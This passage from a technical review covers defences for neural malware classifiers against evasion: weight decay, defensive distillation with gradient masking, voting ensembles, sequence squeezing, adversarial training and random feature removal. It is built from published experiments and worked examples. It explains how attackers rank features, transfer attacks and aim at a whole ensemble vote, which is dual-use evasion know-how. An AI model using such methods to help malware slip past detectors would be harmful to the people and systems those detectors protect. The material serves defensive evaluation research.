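The linear model suggests how weight decay could make evasion easier. If training shrinks the weights of the program with four features from 1.5 to 1.1 each but leaves the threshold at 3.5, the program's total falls from 6 to 4.4, and removing one feature lowers it to 3.3. Evasion then takes one change instead of two, even though each feature matters less. Something similar may have happened in the Microsoft networks, since their detection rates fell as the penalty grew, but the experiment did not test this.

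The drop in detection also makes the attack success rates hard to compare. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) defines the success rate over malware that the model detects before the attack. Because this set differs between models, the paper attacks only the samples that every model in the comparison detects. Stokes and colleagues don't describe a step like this, or say whether malware that the network already missed counts as a success for the attacker. The figures for weight decay are too high if it does count, but may be too low if it doesn't, because the network will already have missed the borderline samples before the attack.

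### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to compress models by training a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, which carry more information than the labels alone. Papernot and colleagues adapted it as a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), using two networks of the same size and design.

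The method depends on a parameter called the temperature. Before a network outputs probabilities, it produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Let *g* be the logit for malware minus the logit for benign. At temperature *T*, the probability of malware is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>)

An ordinary network uses *T* = 1. A higher temperature moves the probability closer to one half. For example, a gap of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1 and 0.60 at temperature 10. Defensive distillation has four steps.

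1. The defender trains a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature on the ordinary labels.
2. The teacher scores every training file at that temperature. Its probabilities become the soft labels, so a file labelled 1 for malware might now have a label of 0.95.
3. The defender trains a second network, the student, on the soft labels at the same high temperature.
4. The student goes into use at temperature 1.

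Soft labels are more informative when there are many classes. For a handwritten digit, a label of 80% for "7" and 20% for "1" indicates that the two digits look alike. With two classes, the label conveys only how certain the teacher was. This may be one reason distillation has helped malware classifiers less than it first seemed to help image classifiers.

### Why a small derivative is weak protection

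Stokes and colleagues justify the defence with the derivative of the output at temperature *T*. For two classes, it simplifies to

∂*p*/∂*x*<sub>j</sub> = (1/*T*) · *p*(1 − *p*) · ∂*g*/∂*x*<sub>j</sub>

They conclude that the derivative shrinks as the temperature rises, so the model becomes less sensitive. But the student does not run at the high temperature. It runs at temperature 1, where the factor 1/*T* disappears. Differentiating *p* with respect to *g* gives e<sup>−*g*</sup>/(1 + e<sup>−*g*</sup>)², which equals *p*(1 − *p*), and the chain rule then gives

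∂*p*/∂*x*<sub>j</sub> = *p*(1 − *p*) · ∂*g*/∂*x*<sub>j</sub>

The derivative can still be tiny, because training at a high temperature produces large logits. Suppose the student learns to output a probability of 0.95 for a piece of malware at temperature 10. This requires *g*/10 = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the gap is 29.4. At temperature 1, the same gap gives a probability so close to 1 that *p*(1 − *p*) is nearly zero.

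| Training temperature | Gap needed for an output of 0.95 | *p*(1 − *p*) at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 0.0475 |
| 2 | 5.89 | 0.0028 |
| 10 | 29.4 | 1.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| 100 | 294 | about 10<sup>−128</sup> |

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every feature of a given file, so shrinking it makes the model look extremely insensitive without changing which feature has the largest derivative. An attacker who ranks features by ∂*g*/∂*x*<sub>j</sub> alone gets the same ranking at any size of *p*(1 − *p*).

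A large gap also does not mean that the attacker needs more changes. Suppose an ordinary network has a gap of 2.94 for a program, and removing any one of several indicators lowers it by 1. Three removals bring the gap to −0.06 and the score below 0.5. If the student learns the same function on a scale ten times as large, the gap is 29.4, each removal lowers it by 10, and three removals are still enough. Distillation adds robustness only if the student learns a different function, for example one that relies on more indicators.

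An attack can still fail for numerical reasons. Neural-network software commonly uses 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds a probability of 1 − 1.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> to exactly 1. Depending on how the software computes the derivative, the result may then be zero for every feature, so the attacker can't rank the features. At temperature 100, the factor is too small for the format to represent. Researchers call this gradient masking. The attacker can no longer use the derivatives to choose changes to the input, although the same changes would still reverse the verdict. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, notes that defensive distillation can be seen as an example.

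### The attack on distilled image classifiers

At first, distillation seemed to work very well on images, cutting the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5% in its original tests. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Like the attacks in those tests, this method depends on derivatives, so masked gradients could defeat it.

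In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a small change to the attack defeated the defence. They also confirmed that distilling a digit classifier at temperature 100 increased its logits about as much as the temperature predicts, with the average total size of a digit's ten logits rising from 5.8 to 482.

The original attack failed because it used the derivatives of the logits and treated all changes in them as equally important, which causes problems when there are more than two classes. If a class has a logit of −100, raising it to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, but lowering the leading logit from 10 to 0 can change the predicted class. The attack therefore rejected useful pixels because of irrelevant side effects, and the larger logits of a distilled network made this problem much worse.

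Carlini and Wagner instead used the derivatives of the output probabilities, first dividing the logits by 100 because these derivatives vanish at temperature 1. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack made the distilled network output a digit of the attacker's choice for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network and changed slightly more pixels. Carlini and Wagner concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but the comparison provides no evidence that distillation made the network more secure.

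Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduces three further attacks, which succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. It also defeats distillation by transfer, in which images that an undefended network misclassifies with high confidence also fool the distilled network. Transfer is a useful test for a defender because it needs no derivatives from the distilled network.

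### Distillation of static malware classifiers

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, made an early attempt to use distillation on malware classifiers. They used the DREBIN dataset, with 129,013 Android apps and 545,333 static features. Their attacker could add up to 20 entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, but could remove nothing. Before distillation, the attack worked on about 64% of the malware that the network had detected. Distillation generally cut this to around 40%, and to 38.5% in one configuration.

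Even without an attack, the defended networks missed considerably more malware, and the number of features the attacker had to add hardly changed. Grosse and colleagues compare their result with the roughly 5% that Papernot and colleagues reported for images, and leave open why distillation helps less with sparse binary data.

Kouzemtchenko repeated the experiment two years later, and distillation appeared to work far better. Attacks succeeded against his undefended network 96.7% of the time, a higher rate than in the earlier experiment. After distillation, they succeeded between 3.4% and 6.8% of the time, and the network classified unaltered apps well even at a distillation temperature of 100.

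He then ran a transfer test, in which he generated altered feature vectors against the undefended network and gave them to the network distilled at temperature 100. It misclassified 95.3% of them, so changes that could fool the distilled network still existed, but the direct attack had failed to find them. This matches the prediction in the last row of the table above. With two classes, the ranking of the features is intact in exact arithmetic, so the direct attack most likely failed because the computed derivatives had shrunk to zero.

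Both numbers are for the same defence in the same experiment. A defender who ran only the direct attack would have concluded that distillation stops about 95% of evasion attempts.

### Distillation of behavioural classifiers

Stokes and colleagues distilled their networks at temperatures of 2 and 10. The distilled networks performed about as well as the undefended ones at ordinary detection above an FPR of 0.02%, and all of them could meet the 0.01% target.

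Both versions report that evasion became much harder at the higher temperature, but the charts support this only for shallow networks. The table gives the upper limits read from the chart axes.

| Hidden layers | Undefended | Distilled, temperature 2 | Distilled, temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| 4 | 12% | 12% | 14% |

With one hidden layer, the axis limit halves between the undefended network and temperature 10. With three or four layers, it rises from 12% to 14%, so the best attack may have done slightly better against the distilled network. The real difference could be negligible, though, because an increase in the success rate from 11.9% to 12.1% would be enough to require a taller axis. The axes are also an imprecise guide to success rates. A separate chart that combines the temperature-10 results for all depths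 has an axis up to 20%, although none of the individual charts goes beyond 15%.

Adding layers seems to have helped about as much as distilling. The undefended three-layer network has a limit of 12%, compared with 15% for the distilled one-layer network. A defender who already uses a deeper network may therefore gain little from distillation.

The improvement for shallow networks could be real or partly due to gradient masking. The attacker in this experiment ranks features by the derivative of the classifier's output, and distillation makes this derivative tiny. The attacks did not collapse as they did in Kouzemtchenko's replication, so the derivatives must have remained usable for at least some files. It would help settle the question to rank the features by the logit gap and to test whether vectors that fool the undefended network also fool the distilled one, but Stokes and colleagues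 report neither check. The 2018 version cites Carlini and Wagner's success against distilled image classifiers but reports no comparable attack on the malware networks.

That version's conclusion is also more cautious. It still ranks distillation second among the three defences, behind the voting ensemble, but says distillation "was not that effective" on dynamic data.

*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019), from the security company McAfee, reports a second test on behavioural data. The classifier's input is how often a Windows program makes each of 491 API calls. Huang and colleagues built the attack on a surrogate model and transferred it to the classifier, allowing the attacker only to add calls. The transfer attack avoids the masking problem because it never uses the distilled network's derivatives.

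Distillation at temperature 50 raised the detection of attacked malware from 30.4% to 57.7%. Judging whether this increase reflects greater robustness requires the other results from the same test.

| Samples | Flagged as malware, undefended | Flagged as malware, distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Benign programs | 3.6% | 57.2% |
| Unaltered malware | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Attacked malware | 30.4% | 57.7% |

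The distilled classifier flagged about 57% of samples, whether malicious or benign, so it could not distinguish between them at that threshold. Its higher detection rate for attacked samples is therefore not evidence of robustness.

Huang and colleagues don't explain the collapse. The Microsoft networks stayed accurate when distilled at temperature 10, so the cause may have been the higher temperature or a training run that went wrong. Tests from 2025 or 2026 of either defence on behavioural classifiers are hard to find, and the Microsoft and McAfee experiments both predate 2020. Anyone who wants to rely on distillation today would have to repeat the test on their own classifier, report false positives alongside the attack success rate, and include attacks that do not depend on the distilled network's output derivatives.

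## Voting ensembles against evasion

A voting ensemble combines the votes of unmodified networks, so an attacker has to fool several at once. Weight decay and distillation are instead meant to make a single network harder to fool. The ensemble was clearly the most successful of the three defences in the Microsoft experiment, although the attack may not have been a hard enough test.

### When a majority vote helps

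Stokes and colleagues train an odd number of networks and label a file as malware if more than half of them do. (A partition ensemble, whose members learn from separate parts of the data, is mainly a defence against poisoning.)

Voting helps only if the members fail on different inputs. Suppose an attack fools each member with probability *p*, independently of the others. It fools a majority of three when it fools exactly two members, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

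3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 0.30, this comes to 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%. The same calculation for five members gives 16.3%.

| Chance of fooling each member | How the members fail | Majority of three fooled | Majority of five fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Independently | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 30% | Partly together | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| 30% | Always together | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | Independently | 64.8% | 68.3% |

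The second row shows the case where 20% of the attacked samples fool every member, and each of the others fools any given member with a probability of 12.5%. Extra members can't bring the success rate below 20%, because voting can't catch a sample that fools every member. In the last row, voting helps the attacker, because the attack fools each member more than half the time and a majority is then even more likely to be wrong than a single member.

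The linear model from the discussion of weight decay flagged a program if the weights of the program's features added up to at least 3.5. Three such models, each relying most on a different feature of the same program, show how the members of an ensemble can come to fail on different inputs.

| Member | Weights | Total | Without the first feature | Without the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
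| B | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Votes for "malicious" | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

An attacker can evade any of these models alone by removing one feature, but must remove two to evade the vote. If all three models gave the weight of 3 to the same feature, removing it would evade them all. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) describes earlier defences that make evasion harder in the same way, by training linear classifiers on random parts of the samples or features so that the combined weights are more even.

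### Why members tend to fail together

Real ensembles tend towards the third row of the first table because altered samples that fool one model often fool others too, a property called transferability. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that a transfer attack depends critically on knowing the defender's features. Members of an ensemble usually share features, so an attack on one member already meets that condition for the rest.

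Li and Li measured how well attacks transfer between neural networks that use static features of Android apps. They altered the feature vectors of 800 malicious apps to fool other networks, then tested them on an undefended network. On the DREBIN data, this network recognised 97% of the original apps but only 17% to 37% of the altered ones, depending on the attack. Networks trained on attacked samples still recognised 88% to 98% of the altered apps, so transfer also depends on how robust the receiving model is.

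Changes tuned very closely to one model may transfer less well to others. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a single-step attack through surrogate models succeeded 52.9% of the time and a more elaborate iterative attack 45.2%. They attribute the difference to the iterative attack overfitting to peculiarities of the surrogate. Their abstract doesn't specify whether the features were static or dynamic.

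Rosenberg and colleagues also provide evidence from dynamic features. They attacked a random forest, which is an ensemble of many decision trees, on sandbox traces. It resisted their verdict-only attack no better than the recurrent networks did, although the attacker was allowed to add many calls.

### The Microsoft ensembles

Stokes and colleagues tested ensembles of three and five networks on their 50,000 dynamic features, again allowing 20 changes per file. The scales on their charts of attack success end at 12% for three members and 10% for five, compared with 30% for undefended networks and 20% for networks distilled at temperature 10. Ensembles of three, five and seven members detected unaltered malware about equally well.

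An ensemble needs more computation than a single classifier, both in training and each time it scores a file. With the dimensions given in the paper, a network with one hidden layer has about 8 million weights, and each further layer adds 4 million. Five four-layer networks therefore have about 100 million weights, compared with 20 million for one. All members can use the same trace, so the antivirus engine still has to emulate the file only once. The extra computation matters most for a classifier that runs on the user's own computer.

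The ensembles resisted evasion better than they would have if their networks had failed independently. The undefended chart has gridlines every five points, so the best attack on a single network probably succeeded between 25% and 30% of the time. Even at 25%, independent failures would let the attacker fool a majority of three networks 15.6% of the time and a majority of five 10.4% of the time. Both figures are above the measured limits, even though networks that share their features should fail together more often.

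One possible explanation is that the members relied on different indicators, as in the example with models A, B and C, so 20 changes were often enough to fool one network but not two. Another is that the attack became weaker when the researchers used it against an ensemble. The published results fit both explanations.

The 2018 version of the paper concludes that even the ensemble, its best defence, only makes evasion "more time consuming" for an attacker who uses the Jacobian, and that none of the three defences is completely effective. The 2017 preprint has no such warning.

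### Aiming an attack at the whole vote

In the experiment, the attacker knows the parameters and threshold of every member, but Stokes and colleagues don't explain how the attacker combines them to decide which feature to change. A majority vote has no useful derivative for ranking features by the Jacobian, because its verdict flips only when enough members cross their thresholds, and a tiny change anywhere else has no effect. The researchers must have ranked the features some other way, perhaps by using one member or averaging all of them.

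The choice can change the result. In this made-up example, each of three members has a gap of 1.5 between its malware and benign logits, and the table shows how much removing each indicator would lower that gap.

| Indicator removed | Member A | Member B | Member C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry write | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| New service | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Scheduled task | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Server contact | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

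An attacker who ranks indicators by their importance to member A removes the registry write first. This fools A, but B and C still outvote it. An attacker who ranks indicators by their total importance across all three members removes the server contact first, which fools all three. If the attacker could make only one change, the first method would fail and the second would succeed against the same ensemble.

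An adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, therefore replaces the verdict with a combined score that changes smoothly. If *g*<sub>e</sub> is the logit gap of member *e*, and there are *E* members, the simplest choice is

*G*(*x*) = (1/*E*) Σ *g*<sub>e</sub>(*x*)

The attacker ranks features by the derivative of *G*, changes one, and checks whether the real vote has flipped. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of attacks on image classifiers, describes versions that average the members' probabilities, logits or losses. Logits are safer for an evaluator when members are very confident, because the derivatives of their probabilities can shrink almost to zero, as they do after distillation. The evaluator should also attack smaller groups, since two of three members can decide the vote and changes made only to fool the third are unnecessary.

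If Stokes and colleagues ranked features by a weaker method, their charts would make the ensemble look more robust than it is. This problem is easier to avoid with a soft vote, which averages the members' scores instead of counting their verdicts, because the detector already has a combined score that an evaluator can attack. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), for example, targets a detector that uses a weighted soft vote over static API imports.

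### What adaptive attacks did to other combinations

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one, using image classifiers rather than malware classifiers. One of their targets combined a general digit classifier with specialists trained on subsets of the digits, and took a majority vote when the relevant members disagreed. The adaptive attack tried to minimise the sum of those members' losses. It succeeded on every image and made all the relevant members agree on the wrong digit, so checking for disagreement would not have detected it.

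Fooling the ensemble took changes 81% larger than fooling a single network, by the usual measure of distance between images. He et al. still consider the changes small because they are hard for a person to see. A malware author might disagree, since making 81% more edits to a working program could take much more work.

Another target combined three detectors of altered images and raised an alarm if any of them did. The attack lowered the highest of the three detector scores, which required 60% more distortion. This gain was modest partly because images made to fool either of the first two detectors also fooled the third at least 92% of the time, so the third added little protection. Images made to fool the third detector fooled the others only about a fifth of the time.

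The last combination shows how much an evaluation can depend on what the attacker knows. It compared a classifier's outputs on an image and on two simplified copies, and in its designers' tests it detected altered images with 99.74% accuracy. Those tests used the fast gradient sign method and a Jacobian-based attack, neither of which took account of the detector. He et al. designed an attack against the combination and evaded it on every image they tried. On colour photographs, this took less distortion than evading the stronger component alone.

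These combinations had few kinds of component, and a larger or more varied ensemble might do better. *ATHENA* (2020), also on images, argues that two or three weak defences are unlikely to cover every type of attack, but that many varied ones can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Attackers can also use varied models, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows with Magika, a Google model that identifies file types from static file content. The attacker trains several substitute models with different designs and searches for changes that fool all of them. This attack transferred to the hidden target better than an attack on one substitute, but it could not guarantee evasion.

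*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) compares eight defences for malware classifiers that use static Android features. It tests no voting ensemble, but four of the defences pair a malware classifier with a second model that looks for altered samples. The paper's attack is designed for binary features and accounts for both models. It evaded all four pairs every time within 20 changes, the same number the Microsoft attacker had.

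The strongest defence in that comparison had previously limited 15 attacks to a success rate of at most 16.55% when they could make unlimited changes. The new attack reached 94.56% under the same condition. The Microsoft ensembles might hold up better because they use different data and features, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat success rates from one family of attacks as an upper bound.

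### Ensembles with hardened members

Li and Li combined ensembles with adversarial training, again on static Android features. Their ensemble averages the logits of five networks with learned weights instead of taking a majority vote. A diversified version also trains individual members on different attacks and one member on unaltered apps. The attacks target the ensemble's combined logits, as an adaptive evaluation should.

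The table shows the share of 800 malicious apps that each system still recognised under three of the 26 attacks. The mimicry attack makes malware resemble up to 30 benign apps in turn and keeps the best result. The repeated mixture applies four attacks, keeps the most damaging result, and repeats the process from that result.

| Data and attack | Undefended network | One hardened network | Hardened ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
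|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, Jacobian-based additions | 0% | 92% | 89% | 91% |
| DREBIN, mimicry | 11% | 80% | 83% | 78% |
| DREBIN, repeated mixture | 0% | 65% | 38% | 53% |
| AndroZoo, Jacobian-based additions | 41% | 93% | 89% | 91% |
| AndroZoo, mimicry | 0% | 23% | 49% | 46% |
| AndroZoo, repeated mixture | 23% | 30% | 60% | 73% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement against the Jacobian-based attack, and a single hardened network did slightly better than either ensemble. Against the repeated mixture, the ensembles did much worse than the single network on DREBIN but much better on AndroZoo, a collection of newer apps.

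Li and Li conclude that an ensemble helps when its members are robust enough. This fits the last row of the independence table, where voting made the results of bad members worse, but it fits their own results less well. The single hardened network withstood the mixture better on DREBIN, yet combining networks did harm there. The ensemble's members were not copies of that network, so testing the explanation would require the success rate of each attack against each member.

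They also measured how similarly the members reacted to attack. If *E* equally accurate members have errors that average zero and correlate with each other by ρ, averaging their scores reduces the squared error to

(1 + (*E* − 1)ρ) / *E*

of a single member's. With five members, this is 20% when ρ is 0 and 100% when ρ is 1. The average correlations in the experiment ranged from 0.18 to 0.56, which would give 34% to 65%. The diversified ensemble had the higher correlation under both attacks tested, so training members on different attacks did not make their scores more independent. These percentages are also optimistic. An attack pushes every member's score towards "benign", and averaging can't remove an error that all members share, nor does a correlation coefficient register it.

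The hardened systems flagged many more benign apps. On DREBIN, the false-positive rate rose from 0.32% for the undefended network to 3.66% for the single hardened network and 4.96% for the ensemble. Microsoft's target rate for its behavioural classifier was 0.01%.

VirusTotal combines a more varied set of engines because they come from different companies. Li and Li altered 800 malicious apps to fool their diversified ensemble, rebuilt them as actual apps, and submitted them to the service, which then had more than 70 engines. About 99% of the original apps had been flagged by at least 24 engines, but most of the altered ones were flagged by fewer than 25. No app escaped every engine. Kaspersky, ESET and F-Secure were barely affected, while McAfee, Comodo and Symantec missed many more.

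Some of the altered apps may no longer have been working malware. Li and Li chose ten at random to run in an emulator and excluded two whose originals would not run either. Of the remaining eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three failed to install.

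## Defences designed for behavioural data

Weight decay, distillation and voting ensembles work with any kind of input, so they do not use the structure of a trace. Windows offers several calls for the same job, and calls occur in regular sequences. For example, a program must open a network socket before closing it. Some defences use this structure to detect or undo an attacker's additions. Others train the classifier on attacked samples or randomly hide part of the input.

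### Sequence squeezing

*Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) adapts the defence that He and colleagues had evaded on images. The image defence compares a classifier's outputs on a picture and on simplified copies, such as one with fewer colours. An ordinary picture should get nearly the same output after simplification, while carefully tuned changes may lose their effect. To simplify a list of calls, the team reduced the number of different calls in it.

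1. The defender learns an embedding for each of the 314 calls that the sandbox records.
2. The defender merges the calls with the most similar embeddings into groups until 157 groups remain. The call nearest the centre of each group represents it.
3. When a new trace arrives, the system makes a second version in which each call becomes the representative of its group.
4. The classifier, which needs no retraining, scores both versions. If the scores differ by more than 0.18, the system treats the trace as attacked and reports malware.

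Many groups contain variants of one function. For example, HttpSendRequestA and HttpSendRequestW both send a web request but encode text differently. Malware commonly uses the first, so an attacker might switch to the second to look less suspicious. Squeezing turns the second back into the first. Other groups are looser, such as the one that combines several functions for encrypting data.

With made-up scores and a detection threshold of 0.5, the comparison works like this.

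| Trace | Original score | Squeezed score | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign program | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Benign |
| Altered malware | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 | Malware |
| Malware altered to lower both scores | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Benign |

A large difference means the verdict depends on which variant of a call the program used. This is suspicious because the variants do much the same thing. The last row shows what an adaptive attacker has to achieve.

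The number of groups is a compromise between accuracy and robustness. When the team merged the calls into a third as many groups, unrelated calls ended up together and accuracy fell by 7%. Using two thirds as many groups gave the attacker more options, and the system caught 5% fewer attacked samples.

### How squeezing compared with other defences

Rosenberg and colleagues tested squeezing on the Windows sandbox traces from their earlier attack experiments, but limited hardware restricted them to 54,000 training samples. The attacker could add up to 93 calls to each 140-call window. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time.

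They compared squeezing with adversarial training and with several methods adapted from image recognition. A nearest-neighbour defence finds the training trace most similar to the new one and returns the classifier's output for that trace instead. A variant uses 400 artificial traces from generators trained on benign and malicious behaviour. Another defence looks for "adversarial signatures", patterns of five consecutive calls that occur in attacked traces but never in the benign training traces, and classifies any trace containing one as malware. The team also tested ensembles of nine networks. In the subsequence ensemble, each network's input starts ten calls later than the previous one's, so a few calls added in one place may leave some networks unaffected.

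The table gives the share of attacked malware that each system caught, followed by its performance on unaltered programs.

| Defence | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Adaptive attack | Accuracy | FPR | Extra cost per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 91.8% | 0.89% | – |
| Sequence squeezing | 87.0% | 48.6% | 38.8% | 90.8% | 0.99% | Low |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.8% | 56.1% | 11.7% | 87.9% | 1.32% | High |
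| Nearest artificial trace | 50.5% | 57.4% | 13.2% | 64.6% | 3.85% | High |
| Ordinary ensemble | 47.9% | 73.0% | 19.7% | 92.6% | 0.81% | High |
| Subsequence ensemble | 86.3% | 56.8% | 22.7% | 92.3% | 0.84% | High |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.4% | 75.4% | 11.7% | 91.8% | 0.89% | Low |
| Adversarial training | 48.3% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 91.8% | 0.91% | None |

Squeezing has "low" overhead but still doubles prediction time, because the classifier runs twice. The nine-member ensembles take nine times as long. Squeezing's loss of accuracy is also slightly larger than it looks. With equal numbers of malicious and benign test samples, accuracy is the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, so the undefended classifier caught about 84.5% of unaltered malware and squeezing about 82.6%. The same calculation gives 33% for the nearest artificial trace, which makes that defence useless in practice.

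The abstract reports that the defence cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 15%. That roughly matches the white-box result for squeezing, where 13% of attacked samples got through. In the black-box test, 51% got through, and an adaptive attacker succeeded 61% of the time. *Sequence Squeezing* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021), the conference version, repeats the 15% in its abstract and describes squeezing as better than all the baselines. In the preprint's white-box test, the nearest-neighbour defence did slightly better but raised more false alarms.

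The white-box attacker did worse against squeezing than the black-box attacker, which is odd because the white-box attacker knew more about the model. A white-box attacker can also use the black-box method, so 87% is not a realistic detection rate against someone who knows the model. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that changes which transfer from a surrogate model differ in kind from changes tuned to the target, and that merging similar calls may affect them less. Squeezing may therefore mainly remove changes that are closely tuned to the target. The web-request example also differs from the tested attacks, because its attacker replaces a call, while the tested attacks only insert calls.

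The later version of the preprint adds adaptive attacks, which target the defences themselves and which an earlier version left to future work. Every defence did much worse against them. Squeezing still had the best result, at 38.8%. Adversarial signatures caught three quarters of the samples in both standard tests but only 12% of the adaptive samples, presumably because the attacker could avoid the known patterns.

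The value of partial protection depends on the attacker. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that an attacker who needs one particular piece of malware to work loses a lot of time when a defence stops it. They consider an attacker who has many samples and needs any one of them to work less realistic. With ten samples, such an attacker would have a 75% chance of getting at least one through even at the white-box detection rate of 87%, if detections were independent.

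### Adversarial training

Squeezing leaves the classifier alone and changes its input. Adversarial training instead changes the classifier, by including attacked malware with its correct label in the training data. Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over *n* samples. In the notation of Li and colleagues, slightly simplified, this is

min<sub>θ</sub> (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*F*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>)

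where *F*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the model's score for sample *i* and *y*<sub>i</sub> its label. The adversarial version adds a maximum inside the sum:

min<sub>θ</sub> (1/*n*) Σ max<sub>δ ∈ Ω<sub>i</sub></sub> *L*(*F*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> + δ), *y*<sub>i</sub>)

The maximum is the largest loss that any permitted change in Ω<sub>i</sub> can cause on each sample, and training adjusts the parameters to make that loss small. For benign programs, Ω<sub>i</sub> contains only "no change", since nobody disguises a harmless program as malware. For a call sequence, *x*<sub>i</sub> + δ stands for the trace after the attacker inserts calls.

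Defenders can't compute the maximum loss exactly because there are too many possible changes to check. With 314 call types and 140 positions, there are about 44,000 ways to insert a single call into a window, and each further call multiplies that number. Defenders therefore use an existing attack to search for a damaging change, and train the model to resist whatever the attack finds. If three possible changes would cause losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, and the attack finds only the one that causes 0.9, training lowers that loss but may leave the 1.6 unchanged. A different attack could then find the more damaging change later.

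Li and colleagues also conclude from their survey of the field that the effectiveness of adversarial training depends on how well the defender can identify the most powerful attack. They add that there is no theoretical evidence that a model trained on some attacked samples will resist others. For example, Li and Li's single hardened network withstood Jacobian-based additions to the AndroZoo apps but mostly failed against the mimicry attack.

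To defend a network that classifies call sequences, Rosenberg and colleagues retrained it after replacing 14,000 of the 27,000 malicious training samples with versions altered by their black-box attack. The retrained network caught 99% of malware with randomly chosen additions, but that attack hardly worked even without a defence. It caught only 12% of malware in a new black-box attack, although it had trained on examples of the same method. The attack may have found new weaknesses in the retrained network, since the attacker in this test has full access to it. That would not explain why the white-box attack was less successful than the black-box one, with 48% of malware caught.

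A single round of training like this falls well short of the min-max objective, which requires new attacks as the parameters change. The result is therefore poor evidence against adversarial training in general, but it does show that adding old attack samples to the training data may achieve very little.

### Random feature removal

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, tried to avoid giving the attacker a fixed model to attack. Their network ignores a random selection of each file's features, both in training and in use. It multiplies the feature vector *x* entry by entry with a mask *I* of zeros and ones, written *x* ⊙ *I*, so each zero deletes a feature. The share of deleted features varies slightly from file to file in training but stays at a chosen average in use, where the positions are still random.

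The behavioural data came from Windows audit logs, which recorded events such as a program loading a library. Some logs came from computers on a company network and others from sandbox runs. Each of the 10,000 binary features showed whether a particular event, or sequence of up to three events, occurred. The team trained on 26,078 samples and tested on 6,000, half of them malicious.

The white-box attacker could add up to ten features but could not remove any. An added feature could represent, for instance, the malware loading an extra system library, which the researchers considered harmless to its function. They altered only the feature vectors, as Stokes and colleagues had done at Microsoft.

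The attacker knows the network's parameters and the average deletion rate but not the mask. In the test, the attacker guesses a mask *I*\*, calculates the best change δ for the full network, and applies δ ⊙ *I*\*. The real mask *I* then deletes part of what remains, leaving δ ⊙ *I*\* ⊙ *I*. At a deletion rate of 80%, two of ten added features survive on average. The mask also deletes 80% of the malware's own features, so the network has to learn to recognise malware from the remaining fifth.

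Wang and colleagues generated a separate set of attacked samples for each network.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered programs | Attacked malware still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| Dropout | 93.2% | 14.0% |
| Adversarial training | 92.7% | 26.1% |
| Random feature removal, 80% | 93.1% | 62.3% |
| Random removal and adversarial training | 94.8% | 68.8% |

Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training but not in use, so the attacker again has a fixed target. Comparing it with random removal suggests that randomness in use matters. The proportion of features removed also matters. Recognition of attacked malware was only 36.5% with 10% of the features removed and reached 64.9% with 90% removed, but accuracy at that higher rate fell to 90.9%.

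Adversarial training appears to have made the network easier to fool, but dropout confounds the comparison. According to the paper's list of settings, the adversarially trained network also used 50% dropout, which alone cut recognition to 14%. Adding adversarial training to dropout nearly doubled recognition.

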